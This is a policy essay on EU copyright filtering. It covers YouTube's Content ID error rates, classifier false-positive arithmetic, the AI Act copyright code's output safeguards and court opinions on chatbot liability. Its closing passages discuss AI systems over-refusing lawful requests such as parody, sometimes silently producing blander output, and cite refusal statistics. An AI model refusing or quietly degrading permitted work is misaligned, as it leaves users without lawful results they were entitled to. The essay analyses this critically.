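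Ordinary disputes allow a more reliable comparison over time. Users disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025 and won 67% of the disputes, overturning about 0.35% of all claims, up from 0.27% in the second half of 2023.

Some of the claims that YouTube counts as monetised in its 2025 figures may actually block videos. Since October 2024 YouTube has classed new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts, its short-video format. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, any active claim on a Short of that length blocks it, whatever the rightholder chose. If the three-minute parody were vertical, it would be blocked even if the studio had asked only for the advertising money.

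### Evidence from outside YouTube

Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID directly by uploading recordings and compositions whose copyright status they could check and noting which ones the system flagged. In their preliminary draft, they report that the matching was largely accurate, but that the system flagged nearly half of the uploads that should have gone unflagged. Incomplete or unverified ownership data often caused these errors. For example, YouTube doesn't ask rightholders when a copyright expires, so they can keep claiming a composition after it enters the public domain, until a user objects.

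The "nearly half" is a share of lawful test uploads, which used music the researchers chose to probe the system. Paul Keller's 0.005% is a share of all claims, so both figures can be right. A flag also doesn't necessarily block an upload. Still, users dispute fewer than 1% of real claims, and the audit makes it harder to treat that low rate as evidence of a low error rate.

YouTube also makes mistakes outside Content ID. In October 2026 it removed Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a nineteenth-century Bulgarian folk song, after a company called Media Nov Records claimed it with an automated takedown tool. YouTube rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Because this was a takedown request, estimates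 based on fast-track appeals would not include it.

Only a comparison over time or between countries could show what Article 17 changed. Dergacheva and Katzenbach attempted one with 83,676 videos from German and French channels, which other researchers had recorded in 2019. By June 2022, 6,311 of them were unavailable. YouTube cited a copyright complaint for eight of them. It gave no reason for 3,145, and another 383 had disappeared along with their channels, which YouTube can delete after three copyright strikes. Dergacheva and Katzenbach counted these unexplained cases as copyright-related if the video belonged to a genre that attracts many claims, such as music, film or gaming, which gave them 1,819 videos, or 2.17% of the sample.

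Dergacheva and Katzenbach then excluded videos that had become private and compared Germany with France. About 64% of the German removals were probably related to copyright, against 40% of the French ones. Germany's law took effect in August 2021, and France adopted its own that November. They think the most plausible explanation for the gap is that Germany's law came first, though they say they cannot prove it.

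The timing makes this explanation doubtful. The data doesn't show when between 2019 and 2022 each video disappeared, and for most of that period neither country had the new law. Germany was only about four months ahead, and its law had unusually strong protection against wrongful blocking. The method also depends on genre, so Germany would score higher if its sample contained more music and gaming videos. It also can't distinguish lawful videos from infringing ones, or YouTube's removals from users' own.

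The study also found that channels were less evenly spread across genres in 2022, especially in Germany. But YouTube had dropped several genre labels in the meantime, including Gaming and Movies, which could explain some of the change.

Dergacheva and Katzenbach compare their 2.17% with earlier research. Gray and Suzor found that YouTube had removed about 1% of a sample of 76.7 million videos for apparent copyright violations. Erickson and Kretschmer found that 15.5% of the parodies they followed had disappeared, although they treated every missing video as a possible copyright removal. If parodies are removed that much more often than other videos, an average across all of YouTube doesn't show most of the harm that worried the protesters.

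### Whether the law spread the use of filters

Paul Keller concluded in 2024 that Article 17 had not led platforms to use automated detection more widely. But in June 2026 the European Pirate Party told the Commission, without giving figures, that Article 17 had "driven the widespread adoption" of these systems across major platforms.

The evidence supports what Paul Keller says about YouTube, which launched Content ID in 2007. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed One Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in Six Months* (2024) shows that claims on YouTube rose by 40%, from 722 million in the platform's first half-yearly report to just over a billion in late 2023. But those are worldwide totals, which depend on how much people upload and how many reference files rightholders supply.

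The evidence about other platforms is thinner and points slightly the other way. Most of the changes that Brieske and Peukert found around the time Germany's law took effect involved filtering. That suggests the law widened the use of filters somewhat, but nobody seems to have counted how many platforms adopted them because of it.

Paul Keller acknowledges that his evidence comes from one platform's selective reporting, but says the debate was always mainly about YouTube. In the 30 days before 27 July 2024, YouTube did report more moderation decisions on intellectual property to the EU's public database than any other very large platform, over 946,000 in all, according to Dergacheva and Katzenbach in *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*.

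But if Article 17 changed little at YouTube, YouTube's low error rate is weak evidence about what a filter mandate does. The rate mostly reflects a system that a very rich company built for its own reasons and that usually leaves videos online. Daphne Keller's argument applies more strongly to smaller companies, which may have to filter without comparable tools or rightholders willing to take a share of the advertising revenue. Nobody has published similar figures for these smaller companies.

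### Creators' income

There is no good public evidence that Article 17 brought creators the extra money its supporters promised. YouTube had paid rightholders more than $9 billion through Content ID by December 2022 and more than $12 billion by December 2024, roughly $1.5 billion a year between those dates. But these are worldwide payments from a system that began long before the directive, and they don't show what rightholders would have earned without Article 17.

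Paul Keller thinks outsiders cannot settle the question. He infers from the silence of both platforms and rightholders' organisations that the effect on authors and performers has probably been "limited at best". His guess is reasonable, since the industry publicised its value gap figures when it wanted the law. But licensing deals are often confidential, and either side might have reasons to stay quiet.

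Payments to rightholders may not reach creators. The directive's Article 18 entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate pay, and Article 19 entitles them to information about what their work earns. The European Pirate Party considers both rights largely unenforceable, because creators have to take legal action against their own publisher or producer and often can't check the earnings data. Independent musicians may also lose income when Content ID fails to match their work. In the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, the system flagged about 90% of works represented by major labels but only around half of the others.

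## Mandated AI classifiers and filters on AI output

Outside copyright, laws against unlawful posts often can't rely on matching posts to reference files, because no such file exists for a newly written threat. To find such a threat automatically, a platform needs a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether new material belongs to a forbidden category.

### Classifiers on what people post

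Matching software is unlikely to flag a silent holiday video, because the video contains nobody else's work. A classifier scores every post, so it can flag any of them, including that video, for scoring too high.

Suppose people post a billion items and 1 in 10,000 is unlawful. A classifier that catches 99% of the unlawful items and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones would block 99,000 unlawful items and about 10 million lawful ones. Lawful items would make up 99% of what it blocks, despite the low error rates, because they are so much more common. The next table shows the results for lower rates of wrongful flags, with the other assumptions unchanged.

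| Lawful items wrongly flagged | Lawful items blocked | Lawful share of all blocked items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 9% |

A platform can reduce wrongful blocks by blocking only the posts its classifier scores highest, but it then misses more unlawful posts. If a law punishes only the misses, the platform has a reason to accept more wrongful blocks.

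The best-known real figure comes from Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. According to EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This only makes sense as a share of deletions, since Facebook was not removing three-quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts. The classifier in the illustration would produce the same 77% if about 3 posts in 1,000 were unlawful, so the figure doesn't prove that Facebook's model was badly built. Models may still be weak in some languages. EFF cites a 2025 report that found inconsistent training data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired too few people who spoke them.

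Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2018 that 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed had been flagged by AI before any person saw it. That number is much more flattering, but both could be true of the same tool, because his measures the share of removals that began with software, not the share that were correct.

In the first part of the series, EFF concedes that automation can spare human moderators some horrific work, and that AI models could become "more precise, accurate, and dynamic" with training. It adds that "the jury is still out". This is softer than its 2018 opposition to filtering infrastructure. EFF now treats automated moderation as permanent and sets out conditions for companies to use it, including high confidence in a tool's accuracy and a clear route of appeal. But most of the series concerns companies' voluntary moderation,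 so it is weak evidence that EFF would accept a legal mandate.

Two much-discussed measures stop short of such a mandate. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which matching can find. The EU's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material went further and would have let authorities order messaging services to look for known images, also by matching, and for new images and grooming, which require classifiers. The version that member states agreed in November 2025 left scanning voluntary. EDRi and Pirate politicians, who had fought Article 17, also fought this proposal, but mainly on the grounds of encryption and the privacy of messages, which were not at issue in 2019.

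### The EU's code of practice for AI models

Campaigners have drawn on Article 17 more directly in the dispute over output filters, which stop an AI system from producing or showing certain material. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they do. Alexander Peukert, who had worked with Brieske on a study of German platforms' compliance, co-chaired the working group for its copyright chapter.

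The drafters changed their approach to output in every version of the GPAI Code of Practice. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the first draft placed duties on finished AI systems that would in effect have required output filters. The drafters removed those duties after AI companies and civil-society groups objected.

The second draft moved the duty to the model. Under its Measure 2.9, companies would make "best efforts", the phrase used in Article 17, to prevent overfitting, where a model sticks too closely to its training data. The aim was to stop systems built on the model from producing infringing output "identical or recognizably similar" to works used in training. In January 2025, *From Upload to Output Filters* (De Cock, 2025) warned that the measure could still amount to a filter requirement and asked the drafters to delete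 it.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the similarity test. It targeted systems that "repeatedly" generate infringing output and focused on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce its training data. COMMUNIA welcomed that change, but the working group's chair later had doubts because memorisation has no legal definition.

Measure 1.4 of the final code, published on 10 July 2025, commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content "in an infringing manner". Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open source, warn users against such uses.

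This is much looser than Measure 2.9. A company could filter output, remove duplicate works from its training data or train the model not to recite long passages. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* describes a meeting at which signatories compared methods. One method combined training on licensed material with an attribution system that identifies similarities between output and sources, which is close to matching.

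The words "in an infringing manner" leave room for lawful parody and quotation, but the chapter has no equivalent of Article 17(7)'s ban on blocking lawful uploads. The complaint procedure in Measure 1.5 is only for rightholders, so the chapter gives users no procedure for contesting a model's refusal of a lawful request.

### Parliament's resolution and the copyright review

Axel Voss, who steered the 2019 directive through Parliament, was also rapporteur for the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution adopted on 10 March. Paragraph 26 urges the Commission to explore measures against infringing AI output, provided they do not prevent non-infringing output. The measures would have to exempt the same uses as Article 17(7), such as quotation and parody, plus private use and incidental inclusion.

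COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) welcomed these safeguards while recommending that Parliament reject the report as a whole. Campaigners had to fight for comparable protection in the 2019 directive, but this time the safeguards were in the report before anyone had proposed a law. Parliament was less careful about remedies, as paragraph 14 calls for a complaint mechanism with deadlines and "effective redress for rights holders" but does not mention users.

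The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* responds to paragraph 26 with a study that will examine how technology, including AI, can help prevent, detect and remove infringing content "without affecting legitimate uses". The Commission says the results will help companies implement the code's copyright chapter, which it expects to update over time. Output filters could therefore become the expected standard without a new law, much as Content ID did under Article 17.

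On 18 May 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence on the 2019 directive and a possible new law (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reports that Brussels preferred a separate "targeted initiative" to reopening a directive adopted after such a fierce fight. The AI options discussed in Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* cover information about the works used, licensing disputes, pay for creators and the impersonation of performers, but not output filters.

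A second consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. It covered AI, live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

### When a chatbot's provider is liable

The Court of Justice may put more pressure on AI companies than the voluntary code does. On the day the consultation closed, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the Court's first case on generative AI. The case concerns a separate right that Article 15 of the 2019 directive gives press publishers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes publishers' worry that chatbot summaries based on their articles will replace the articles and cost publishers revenue.

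The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out the Advocate General's test for when a chatbot infringes a publisher's right. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article. It can infringe the right if it bypasses a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if its answer copies the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Under this test, the provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

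Rijo (2026) writes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the publisher's own example probably fails this test. A user had asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* takes the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. That seems right, although the judges are free to disagree with Szpunar. His second ground for liability works like Article 17(4), since it pushes companies towards a filter without ordering one. Such a filter could catch copied paragraphs by matching them to the original text. Close paraphrase is harder to catch, since the software would have to separate an article's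 facts from their expression. But while Content ID can't edit a parody to make it acceptable, a chatbot can rewrite an answer more loosely, or shorten it and link to the article.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, puts similar pressure on image generators. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026 under an amendment to the AI Act. It does not require every image generator to have a filter, but a general system that undresses people on request does what the banned apps do, so its provider's safest course is to block such requests. This filtering puts much less lawful material at risk than copyright filtering does, because a fake nude made without the person's consent is rarely a borderline case.

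### How far the comparison with upload filters holds

De Cock argues that output filters are worse than upload filters. She lobbies for technology companies and non-profits, so some of her clients may gain from lighter rules. An upload filter checks something a person has decided to publish, while an output filter acts before anyone knows what the user will do with the result, which often determines whether copying counts as parody or criticism. Most chatbot output stays private, and if the user later publishes it, Article 17 and the other copyright rules already apply. She fears that output filters would police "private thought experiments", and that a similarity test would extend copyright to an artist's style.

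The obvious reply is that YouTube stores what other people made, while an AI company's own system produces the output. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". According to an opinion piece in Live Science, the Munich court distinguished between a service that points users to sources and one that combines claims into a single authoritative answer.

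Treating the company as the speaker makes liability easier to justify, but it may also weaken the limits on filtering. In the Polish case, the Court derived its rule against "independent assessment" from the ban on general monitoring, which protects services that host other people's material. A company that checks its own system's output may not be able to rely on that ban. Even if the company is the speaker, the user still has an interest in receiving the answer. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case for protecting AI output in the US on the reader's right to receive information, which Article 11 of the EU Charter also protects.

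De Cock's point about privacy is strongest for a single answer to a single user and weaker if a chatbot gives the same copied passage to everyone who asks. Szpunar thinks a provider generally infringes the publisher's right to make an article available to the public when the article's expression is systematically recognisable in such answers. A filter could address both concerns by detecting passages that a model repeatedly reproduces, as the third draft of the code suggested.

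Article 17's filters compare uploads with lists supplied by rightholders, while Measure 1.4 covers all protected training content, for which nobody supplies a list. The company may hold the texts, but it can't tell from them who owns each one or whether the copyright has expired, a problem YouTube already has. Without a list, a company may be tempted to block anything that looks similar. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the CSPLA questionnaire on AI-generated outputs* (2025) points out that resemblance is not enough for infringement, which requires copying of protected expression.

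An AI system may have more information about context, however. De Cock wrote in January 2025 that generative AI lacks the awareness to judge parody or critique. That objection is weaker now than when she made it. Matching software certainly lacks that awareness, but a newer language model can read a script and explain which film it mocks and how. If the maker of the 12-second parody asks a video generator for a spoof of a famous scene, the request states the purpose. People can lie about their purpose, though, and recognising a joke doesn't settle whether the law allows it.

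If the generator refuses anyway, the maker has nothing to appeal, because there is no blocked file and no studio has to give its reasons. The maker can rephrase the request or try another system, which is easier than a YouTube dispute that can last for weeks. But the maker may not notice a refusal, for example if the system just produces a blander scene. Disputes and appeals made it possible to estimate roughly how many of YouTube's blocks were wrongful, but output filters leave no such record.

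Some AI companies measure refusals themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that filters against help with dangerous weapons had raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 follow-up reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version. At that rate, a billion requests would still lead to 500,000 refusals, some of them justified. These filters cover a narrow subject in which parody and quotation hardly matter, so a copyright filter could do much worse, but there are still no good figures for wrongful copyright refusals.

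Daphne Keller's work on over-removal, discussed earlier, is about takedown demands and filters for what people post. Applying it to chatbots is an inference, and the work only partly carries over. An AI company that fears a lawsuit has the same reason to refuse doubtful requests as a platform has to delete doubtful posts. But customers pay the AI company for useful answers, so it loses more from refusals than YouTube loses from one deleted video. This should limit over-refusal in popular uses such as coding and office work. It gives less protection to someone who wants to parody a film, because few customers would leave over a refused parody, while a single studio can sue.
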